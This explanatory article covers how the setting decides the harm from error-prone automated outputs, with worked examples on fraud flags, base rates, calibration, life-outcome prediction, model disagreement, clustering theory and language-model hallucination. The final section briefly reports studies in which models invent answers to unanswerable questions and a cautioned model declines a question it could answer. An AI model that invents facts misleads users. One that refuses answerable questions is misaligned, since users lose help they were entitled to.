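# How the Setting Determines the Harm from Acting on Uncertain Automated Outputs

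## What lies between an automated output and a harm?

An automated output is anything a computer system produces from the data it receives, whether a number, a label, a grouping, a text or an action that the system takes itself. Banks use outputs to price loans, and welfare offices use them to pick out claims for investigation. Any output may be wrong, and engineers usually report how often this happens as an error rate. But the same error rate can lead to very different amounts of harm, meaning loss to someone's health, liberty, money, rights or opportunities. Much of the difference comes from the setting, also called the context of use: who acts on the output, for what purpose, on whom, with what checks, and how mistakes can be corrected.

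*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) compares predicting whether an offender will reoffend with predicting whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. Researchers formulate the two tasks almost identically, but the stakes for the person differ. A court may keep a defendant in jail partly because of the first prediction, while a hospital may use the second only to arrange an extra follow-up visit.

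### The chain from output to consequence

Suppose a bank uses an automated system to screen card payments for fraud. The system receives an input (the amount, the place, the customer's past spending) and produces an output, a flag on one payment. An employee reads the flag, decides how much weight to give it, and then acts by freezing the account, calling the customer, or letting the payment go through. The action has a consequence. A freeze, for example, may cause the customer to miss a rent payment. The bank may then correct the mistake by unfreezing the account the same afternoon and refunding the late fee, or it may leave the customer's complaint in a queue for a month.

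A wrong flag harms the customer only if it gets through all of these links. The employee may recognise the payment as a yearly holiday booking, or a phone call may settle the matter before anyone freezes anything. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to put an AI system into use, treats a failure and a harm as different events for this reason. Where people can measure the loss on a scale, such as money or hours of lost service, Srivastava splits the average loss from failures into three factors:

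expected loss = probability of a failure × probability that the failure leads to harm × average severity of that harm

Suppose the bank's system wrongly flags 2 payments in 100, 1 wrong flag in 10 ends in a loss for the customer, and the average loss is £50. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × £50, or 10 pence per payment. If the bank then stops checking flags, so that every wrong flag ends in such a loss, the expected loss rises to £1 per payment, even though the software hasn't changed. The multiplication follows from the definition of probability, but Srivastava warns against treating it as a proven way to forecast losses. Testing the software measures only the first factor, the rate of wrong flags, so evidence about the other two has to come from the bank and its customers.

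Harm can also arise without any error, through misuse or through a system working as its owner intended, and greater accuracy does not prevent such harm. A fraudster can use a text generator to write a flawless letter. A lender may refuse an applicant a loan because of a credit score that correctly puts the chance of default at 40 per cent.

People vary most at the middle of the chain, where someone decides how far to rely on the output. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, describe the usual view of AI harms as damage that comes about through human reliance on a system's capabilities. How much room a person has to exercise judgement depends on how the organisation has arranged the work. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental economic body, distinguishes four arrangements in its framework for classifying AI systems:

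- the system cannot act, and a person uses or ignores its output at will;
- the system acts if a person agrees;
- the system acts unless a person vetoes the action;
- the system acts with no human involvement.

The bank could run the same fraud detector in any of these ways. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make a related distinction between a recommendation, which people evaluate, and a decision, which takes effect without them. If software applies a recommendation automatically, it becomes a decision, even if the model stays the same.

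Outsiders can find it hard to tell how autonomous a system is. In a survey for the OECD, 151 people each classified one of seven systems, including a credit scorer and a voice assistant. The question about the system's autonomy had three possible answers, and average agreement was only 56 per cent.

### Five kinds of system

A predictive system estimates an unknown value from known ones. A weather app that gives a 30 per cent chance of rain is an everyday example.

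A classifying system assigns each case a label from a fixed set. The European Commission's example is a spam filter, which learns patterns from old emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, then labels new mail. Many classifiers first calculate a score and apply the label when the score passes a cut-off, so there is little difference between prediction and classification.

A clustering system groups cases by similarity, without correct labels to learn from. A photo app may group pictures that seem to show the same face and leave the user to supply the name. Drug companies looking for new treatments also group chemical compounds by their similarity to existing medicines.

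A language system produces text, such as a chatbot's draft of a letter to a landlord. A goal-seeking system chooses actions to reach an objective. For example, a software agent told to book the cheapest train home would search for trains, compare fares, fill in the forms and pay.

One product may combine several of these. A self-driving car classifies the objects around it, predicts where they will move, and steers towards a destination. A bank can connect a fraud detector to a program that freezes accounts. Combining models often improves accuracy, but the OECD cautions that errors can also spread and multiply, especially when a later model does not properly account for the uncertainty in an earlier one. If the car's vision software labels a cyclist as a signpost, the software that predicts movement may assume that the object will stay still.

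Goal-seeking systems also remove a step between output and harm. A forecast, label, cluster or draft letter has no effect until a person or another program acts on it, but a goal-seeking system's output is itself an action, so nobody reads it first unless the operator has added an approval step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the important difference between AI agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act, directly affecting their surroundings and the systems they connect to. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the added autonomy will make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

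Checks on an agent therefore have to come elsewhere in the chain. An operator can limit in advance what the agent can do. Srivastava's example is a server that rejects any refund above a set limit, whatever text the model produces. The operator can also make actions easy to undo. An agent that books the wrong train does little damage if the ticket is refundable.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people tend to mix up in ordinary speech. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines a hazard as a potential source of an adverse outcome, such as a bottle of bleach or a swimming pool. A harm is the adverse outcome itself, such as a chemical burn or a drowning. Risk covers both how likely the hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026),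 on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Usage varies a little. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident" as one that has led to harm. Under these definitions, a wrong fraud flag that an employee catches in time could count as a hazard. The same flag followed by a missed rent payment could count as an incident, provided the loss is a kind of harm on the OECD's list.

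The distinction between hazard and risk matters for language systems because the risk from a false statement depends heavily on the reader's purpose. Derczynski and colleagues observe that false or misleading information may be a high risk when a user asks for political information and a low one in creative writing. A voter who reads an invented polling date may miss the election, but the same sentence could be exactly what a novelist asked for. A test that scored the sentence alone would not show this difference. Derczynski and colleagues therefore ask anyone who documents a risk to state the conditions under which it does harm, since some outputs are harmless to read and become dangerous only in a particular setting or through repeated use.

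### False alarms, misses and base rates

A system with a yes-or-no output can make two kinds of mistake. It produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a case where the thing it is meant to detect is absent, and a false negative, or miss, when it fails to flag a case where that thing is present. The two mistakes usually affect different people. At the bank, a false alarm inconveniences an honest customer, and a miss lets a thief keep the money.

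The number of each depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are what the system is meant to detect. Suppose the bank screens 10,000 payments, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. The system catches 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest payments.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
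| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15 per cent. An employee who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of fraud" may well mistake a flag for near-proof. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. The system wrongly flags 5 per cent of 9,900 honest payments, which is 495, and correctly flags 90 per cent of 100 fraudulent ones, which is 90.

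The general rule uses three quantities. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of true cases that the system catches, and *f* for the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *b* at 1 per cent, this gives the 15 per cent in the table. If the bank runs the same system on a batch of payments in which 10 per cent are fraudulent, and *s* and *f* stay the same, the share rises to 67 per cent, so a flag is more than four times as likely to be correct.

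Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The system in the table classifies 9,495 of 10,000 payments correctly, or roughly 95 per cent. A system that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly but catch no fraud.

Many systems give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. These systems can also be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives 200 payments a 70 per cent chance of fraud, about 140 of them turn out to be fraudulent. If only 100 do, the system is overconfident at that level, and an employee who trusts its probabilities will freeze too many accounts.

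Calibration alone does not make a system useful. A system that gave every payment in the table a 1 per cent chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify the fraudulent ones. A system calibrated on one set of payments also may not be calibrated on another. If it attaches a 15 per cent probability of fraud to each flag, it is about right where 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent. In the batch where 10 per cent are fraudulent, the true probability is 67 per cent, so the stated one is far too low until someone readjusts it.

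The amount of harm depends on what the bank does with a flag as well as on these figures. If a flag triggers a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment, the 495 false alarms take most people a few seconds to clear up. If it triggers an automatic freeze, 495 payments by honest customers end in a locked account. How probable fraud should be before the bank acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

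### Features of the setting

Six features of a setting strongly affect how much harm results. The most obvious is severity. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water. In a laboratory the spill is a nuisance, but in the home of a person who needs assistance it could cause a fall and a broken hip.

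Reversibility is separate from severity, since some large losses are recoverable and some small ones are not. A bank can return money, but a court cannot return the months someone spent in jail because of a mistaken prediction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate decisions, sets an impact level based partly on the decision's duration and reversibility.

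The number of people affected matters because automated errors often share a cause. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a fleet of self-driving cars with the same software fault does more harm than one bad driver. Human drivers also make mistakes often, but they seldom all make the same one at the same junction.

The harm also depends on how easily someone can notice the error. A customer whose account is wrongly frozen finds out at the till and complains. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved, and the employer never meets the applicant, so it has nothing to check the rejection against. Such errors can continue for years without showing up in anyone's figures.

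Once someone notices an error, whether it stands depends on how easy it is to appeal. The OECD distinguishes the ability to challenge or correct an output from the ability to reverse it afterwards, and a person may have one without the other. For example, winning an appeal over a wrongly refused school place helps little if the ruling comes after the school year has ended.

The last feature is the affected person's power to refuse. The people who use a system are often not the people it affects. Bank employees use a credit score, for example, but the result affects loan applicants. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes among its criteria whether people can reasonably opt out of an outcome and whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system. People can ignore a film recommendation they dislike, but those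 who depend on a state benefit can't apply for it at a different welfare office.

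## Why are predictions, classifications and groupings uncertain?

A fraud detector can flag an honest payment because the payment details do not reveal who made it, because its developers had too few examples of fraud, because customers have changed their habits, or because the records it learned from were wrong. These four problems affect all kinds of predictions and classifications, and more data helps with only some of them. When a system sorts cases into groups, there may also be no correct grouping to compare its results with.

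### Four sources of uncertainty

People who look identical in the data can have different futures. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study of children born around 2000. An algorithm had predicted each child's school grades at 15 from information gathered between birth and age nine, and the researchers chose many of the children because its predictions for them had been badly wrong. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a settled early childhood. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles mostly did well at an online school when he worked upstairs under his parents' supervision. For one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and he reported an average grade of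 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4. The algorithm had predicted 3.15. The death of Bella's father and Charles's move to the basement both happened after the children were nine, so the algorithm's data could not have included them.

The survey also recorded some existing facts too coarsely. At nine, a girl called Hennessey said she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. She later told the interviewers that she and her mother fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. In the data she looked the same as every other child who gave that answer.

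Lundberg and colleagues split the error of any such prediction into two parts:

average squared error = average spread of outcomes among people with identical records + average squared gap between the prediction and the true mean for people with those records

*Irreducible error* comes from the spread in outcomes among people with identical records, and no algorithm can lower it without new facts about those people. *Learning error* comes from the gap between a system's prediction and the best possible one, and a better algorithm or more cases can lower it. Suppose two children have identical records and end up with grades of 2 and 4. The best single prediction for both is 3, which misses each grade by 1, so the average squared error is 1, all of it irreducible. A system that predicts 3.5 misses by 1.5 and 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is learning error.

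Learning error grows when a system has few cases to learn from and many facts about each. The study had 12,942 facts about each child. Even if each fact had only two possible values, the possible combinations would outnumber all the people who have ever lived, so almost every child is unique. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and let them interact only in pairs, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate, with grades for only 2,121 children. Adding children would reduce learning error but not the irreducible error. Adding facts about each child could reduce the irreducible error, but it would also give the system more to learn, so the total error could rise or fall.

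Even a well-trained system can fail when an organisation uses it on people or in a period unlike those in its training data. A lender that trained its model on loans from an economic boom would probably underestimate defaults in a recession. A change in the base rate is enough to make calibration worse, as with the bank's batch of payments in which fraud was ten times as common. Recent records from the new setting help correct this, while more records from the old one do not.

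Predictions can be uncertain because the program making them was trained on old data. Prisons in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years of release, so complete outcomes exist only for people released at least five years ago. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that the authorities also check who has reoffended only irregularly, because it takes so much staff time, and that RisCanvi often lacks up-to-date training data.

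Finally, records often do not contain what an organisation wants to predict, so developers use a stand-in. A judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no database lists every crime and who committed it. Singh and Castillo note that some risk systems, including the American program COMPAS, learn from re-arrests instead. They object that an arrest has not been scrutinised by a court, and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A system trained on arrests may therefore give higher scores to people whom the police watch more closely. If the police then watch those people even more closely, the resulting arrests will seem to confirm the scores.

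RisCanvi uses a stricter label, which counts a person as reoffending only if they receive a new prison sentence and enter prison. This label can still be wrong, because courts are slow and some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a labelling program, asked sentencing specialists to check random samples of its output, and corrected it until its labels matched the specialists'. The program labelled 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data contains. A larger and cleaner set of labels should reduce learning error, but it still leaves out undetected crimes.

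Medical cost can stand in for illness in the same way. An insurer that wants to offer extra care to its sickest members might train a system on past bills, because it already has them. A seriously ill person who cannot get to a doctor has small bills, so the system would rank that person as healthy. Training it on more bills would not correct this error, because it would still be learning to predict cost.

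### The Fragile Families Challenge

The study that followed Bella and Charles was also the basis of a large public prediction contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran in 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports the results. The contest covered 4,242 families. In five rounds, from the child's birth to age nine, researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. They had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released them to outsiders.

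The organisers picked six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Contestants built models using these outcomes for half the families, then predicted the withheld outcomes for the other half. 160 teams made valid entries. Because every team had the same data and targets, one researcher's method could not easily explain a poor overall result.

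The organisers scored the entries with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error / the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 for grades means the typical error was only about a tenth smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

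A simple model with four variables beat many of the contest entries and did nearly as well as the winners. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education). The fourth was a measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from when the child was nine.

The teams used a wide range of techniques, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all predicted well for many families and poorly for the same few, especially those with unusual outcomes such as very high or very low grades.

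*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* (2025) points out that R² values are hard to compare when some outcomes are much more common than others. In the training data, 21 per cent of carers had lost a job, but only 6 per cent of families had been evicted. The contest also tested only one study and six outcomes. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the intended use, and whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one.

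### Recent attempts to predict lives

Six outcomes are too few to show whether other parts of life are easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. The ten most predictable outcomes, with R² from 0.49 to 0.63, included the child's height and weight, the household's income, and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other.

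Most of the full procedure's complexity did little to improve its predictions. For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues also built a model with a single variable, chosen automatically, and the full procedure's median gain over these models was 0.01. The gain for height was about 0.3, but a model with just two variables, the child's sex and how tall they had been for their age at nine, predicted height almost as well as the full procedure.

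These results come from standard methods and a sample of 2,121 families. A model tailored to one outcome might do better. So might newer methods that Cantrell and colleagues did not test, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data. But their automated procedure performed about as well as the winning entries on the outcomes that also appeared in the Challenge.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested whether far more data would improve predictions. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the task used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The other used government registers covering about six million people, with records of income, education, housing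 and family ties going back to the 1990s.

The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right (*p*) with the share of true cases that the model finds (*r*):

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59. It identified 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but 45 per cent of its positive predictions were wrong. The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. It identified 66 per cent, and a much smaller share of its positive predictions were wrong. The two scores are not directly comparable because F1 depends on the base rate, which was higher in the survey. When Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller error.

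The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A simple model using only those answers scored 0.64, and most of the models that teams built from the survey scored no higher. Adding more people mattered less. The register model improved little when trained on more than about 100,000 people, although its developers had data on four million.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and chance. Chance determined how long conception took, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. Even a model that knew the three personal facts about everyone could not predict the simulated births perfectly, with an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey population, depending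 on how many births the simulation attributed to failed contraception. The best real model scored well below this limit, so missing information, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance must account for the rest of the error. The limit is itself an estimate, which better biological knowledge might raise and which chance events in people's jobs and relationships, left out of the simulation, would lower.

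Some outcomes are easier to predict from unusual kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports good predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. An essay may contain information that a questionnaire misses. However, schooling has changed since that generation was young, so a system trained on their essays might do worse with today's pupils. In the Dutch contest, a language model given life histories as text scored 0.57, slightly below the winning register model, which was built from decision trees. The teams submitted their models in 2024, so their results do not show how well the much stronger language models of 2026 would do.

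### When equally accurate models disagree

Two equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose two models each misclassify 10 out of 100 loan applicants. If their errors don't overlap, the models give opposite predictions for 20 applicants, and whether those 20 get a loan depends on which model the bank happened to install.

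Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied neural networks that read medical images. They trained 50 copies of each of several types of network on each of five kinds of image. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In almost every case, statistical tests could not show that a copy was less accurate than the best one.

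Copies of a network that classified blood cells disagreed on 1.2 per cent of the images, while copies of one that read breast ultrasounds disagreed on 50 per cent. These figures count an image if even one of the 50 copies gave a different answer, so any two copies would disagree less often. But a hospital normally installs only one copy, so some patients' diagnoses could depend on a random number.

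Much of the difference between the tasks comes from accuracy, since models that rarely make mistakes can rarely disagree. The blood-cell networks were correct about 99 per cent of the time. On breast ultrasounds, using a larger version of one network raised average accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the copies also agreed more often. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several copies and deferring to a human expert when the copies disagree.

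Many models can be equally good without disagreeing severely. Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models of reoffending in Catalonia agreed much more than they would in the mathematical worst case. When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the predicted risk levels. This gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt but misses some people who will reoffend.

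*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that disagreement between equally good models can help measure how reliable a prediction is for one person, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. If the models give an applicant conflicting answers, none of them is a sound basis for a decision about that applicant. But agreement does not show that a prediction is right. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams' predictions largely agreed and were wrong about the same children. Comparing models can expose learning error, but models that lack the same crucial fact or learn from the same faulty label may all make the same mistake.

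### Grouping without correct answers

Clustering systems have no labels to learn from, so their uncertainty takes a different form. In k-means, a common method, someone must choose the number of groups in advance. The algorithm then searches for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and their group averages.

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11, 14, 15 and 16 could be the positions in kilometres of nine houses along a road. The best groupings are as follows.

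| Number of groups | Best grouping | Total squared distance |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | all nine together | 264 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 / 9, 10, 11, 14, 15, 16 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 / 9, 10, 11 / 14, 15, 16 | 6 |
| 4 | as with three, but with one group split (six ways tie) | 4.5 |
| 9 | each number alone | 0 |

The numbers 11 and 14 fall in the same group when someone asks for two groups but in different groups when someone asks for three, and neither grouping is a mistake. We cannot choose the number of groups by minimizing the total distance, because it keeps falling as the number of groups rises and reaches zero when every house is its own group.

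### Kleinberg's three conditions

Perhaps a better method could avoid such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, set out three properties that a good clustering method might have and proved that no method can have them all:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, for example by switching from kilometres to metres, does not change the groups.
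- *Richness*: every possible grouping of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together or stay as they were, and points in different groups move further apart or stay as they were, the groups do not change.

To see why the three properties conflict, suppose that a method has all of them. By richness, there is a set of distances, A, for which the method puts every point in its own group, and another set, B, for which it puts all the points in one group. If every distance in B is multiplied by a number large enough that each exceeds the matching distance in A, the method must still put all the points in one group, by scale invariance. But the same enlarged distances can be reached by increasing every distance in A. By consistency, the method must then keep every point in its own group, which contradicts the previous result.

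A method can have any two of the properties. Two simple rules for grouping the nine houses each lack only one. The first puts neighbouring houses in the same group if they are less than 2 apart. It finds three groups when distances are in kilometres but puts each house in its own group when they are in metres, so it lacks scale invariance. The second keeps joining the closest groups until three remain. It lacks richness because it can never produce two or four groups.

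A third rule joins neighbours if the gap between them is less than one-sixth of the largest distance in the data. The largest distance is 15 kilometres, so the limit is 2.5 and the rule produces three groups. If the houses at 1, 2 and 3 move ten kilometres further away, to −9, −8 and −7, the largest distance becomes 25, the limit rises to about 4.2, and the houses at 11 and 14 fall into one group. This breaks consistency, since the only change was that separate groups moved apart. But two nearby settlements can reasonably count as a single place when the third is far away, so the result is not obviously wrong.

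Another reason critics doubt the consistency condition is that it lets points within a group move closer by different amounts, which can create new groups. Suppose that four points at 1, 2, 3 and 4 form one group, and they move to 1.9, 2, 3 and 3.1 while every other group moves far away. No distance within the group has grown, so consistency requires the four points to stay together, although they now look like two tight pairs.

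Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2022), in *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy*, show the same effect with simulated data. They generated points from eight overlapping clouds, and a common rule for choosing the number of groups gave eight. After they moved the points in ways that consistency allows, the rule gave two. They also point out that consistency excludes k-means, one of the most widely used methods, except when the data lie along a line. Their alternative condition covers only changes that pull all points in a group towards its centre by the same proportion. It is compatible with scale invariance and with a weaker form of richness that limits the number of groups.

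Kłopotek and Kłopotek also object to richness. A method that can return any grouping may fit whatever sample it receives, and its groups may reveal little about the next sample. Clustering can still be useful despite Kleinberg's theorem, but whoever chooses a method has to decide which of these properties the task can do without.

### Judging groups by their use

People can measure a spam filter's error rate by reading the emails and checking its labels, but they can't look up whether two houses belong in the same group. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, von Luxburg and Ben-David argue that the error guarantees statisticians use for classification do not suit clustering. They propose checking whether the groups converge as the data grow, and whether they are stable, meaning that similar groups appear in different samples from the same source.

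Testing whether groups are stable can reveal those that arose by chance in one sample, but it cannot always show which grouping is better. If each of the nine houses moves by a hundred metres, the best two groups and the best three groups both stay the same.

Computing the best grouping can also be difficult. In *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities*, Majumdar (2026) proves that this problem belongs, in general, to a class for which no fast method is known. Practical programs therefore take shortcuts, and their results may depend on where they start. Daniely, Linial and Saks (2018) had responded to earlier results of this kind in *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter*, arguing that the hard cases are mostly ones with no good groups to find. They call a grouping good if each point is clearly closer, on average, to its own group than to any other, and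 they show that a computer can find all such groupings quickly when no group is too small. But the same data may have several good groupings. Both the two-group and the three-group answers for the houses pass a demanding version of this test, since every house is at least twice as close, on average, to its own group as to any other.

von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, conclude that people can judge a clustering only by what they want to do with it. A delivery firm with two vans needs two groups of houses, and a firm with three vans needs three. They recommend different tests for different uses, in place of a search for one method that is best everywhere.

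How much evidence a grouping needs also depends on its use. A shop might group its customers by their purchases and send each group a different catalogue. If sales rise, the groups are useful even if they don't reflect real types of people. If sales don't rise, the shop has wasted some postage and can try again next season. A hospital might divide patients who share a diagnosis into groups and give each group a different treatment. If the groups were an accident of the original data, some patients would receive the wrong treatment.

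Before using such groups, the hospital would need to know whether they reappear in new patients. Researchers could check by running the method again on patients from another hospital, without reference to the original groups. Even if similar groups emerged, they might not need different treatments. An older group and a younger group, for example, might respond equally well to the same drug, so the hospital would also need a trial that compared treatments within each group.

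Groupings can affect people greatly even when nobody thinks the groups reveal anything about them. In *Whither Fair Clustering?*, Deepak P (2020) considers an employer with too many job applications to read. A program sorts them into hundreds of groups, and an employee reads one typical application from each, then decides whether to shortlist, reject or look further into the whole group. An applicant near the edge of a group could be rejected because of somebody else's weak application, when a slightly different grouping might have put them on the shortlist.

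## Why are the outputs of language and goal-seeking systems uncertain?

A language system can produce almost any sentence, and a goal-seeking system can take any sequence of actions that its tools allow, so both can be wrong in many more ways than a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels. Some of their errors have the same causes as errors in predictions, such as missing facts and faulty records. Others come from how developers test language models and from the objectives and tools they give goal-seeking systems.

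### Why language models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text how probable any piece of text is. The result is a base model, which developers adjust in post-training so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid, to show that a well-trained base model should make certain errors even if every sentence in its training text is true.

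Suppose a researcher builds a test of true and false statements. Half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text. The other half come at random from a list of a million plausible false ones. The researcher counts the model as judging a statement true if the model gives it a probability above one in a million. The model can make two kinds of mistake:

- It may judge a tenth of the false statements true. There are 100,000 of these, each with a probability above one in a million, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes.
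- It may judge some true statements false. Suppose these make up a tenth of real text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of what it writes also falls below the cut-off. True statements can fill only a little of that tenth if there are far fewer of them than false ones, because each has a probability of at most one in a million. False statements must fill the rest.

Either way, the model writes falsehoods about a tenth of the time. But each mistake affects only half of the test, so it adds just a twentieth to the misclassification rate. This is where the factor of two in the general result comes from:

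share of output that is false ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the share of real text and the share of the model's output to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off. This gap is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score by scaling those probabilities up or down.

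The result matters most for facts that are hard to judge. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can judge only the ones it has read. To estimate how many it has not read, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20 per cent of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model. All 365 dates are equally plausible for these birthdays, so any date the model gives is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

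The exact version subtracts some corrections. With *s* for the share of facts that appear once and *N* for the number of training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent that

share of birthdays wrong ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − calibration gap

If *s* is 20 per cent and the calibration gap is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 per cent with a million examples, rising to 19 per cent with a billion.

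The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each date can be written only one way, and that people ask about the same mix of individuals as the text mentions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. For example, real text contains mistakes, which models can repeat. But a chatbot whose users asked only about celebrities would presumably do better than the formula suggests, because models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong.

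Other errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts them reliably.

### Teaching a model to abstain

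Despite these results, a finished product need not hallucinate. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" more often, but it is harder to make the model do so on the right questions. Post-training also removes some common misconceptions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models much smaller than the leading chatbots. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions, such as a question whose supporting document they had removed, and measured whether each model was more likely to begin its reply with words like "The answer is" or words like "I don't know". On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent. The models' internal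 calculations contained better information than this, since a small extra program that read them chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

Telling a model to be careful can stop it from answering when it should abstain, but can also make it decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions with some older OpenAI models. Without the instruction, GPT-4o gave an answer when it should have abstained on 30 per cent of the questions. With it, the figure fell to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten questions that it had enough information to answer.

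Hintsanen also tested an automatic filter that blocked an answer if the model's replies varied too much or had too little in common with the source text. The filter did badly when two sources contradicted each other, because GPT-4o would pick one and repeat that source's answer. It let through 70 per cent of these unsupported answers. Like agreement between classifiers, agreement between a model's answers does not show that they are right.

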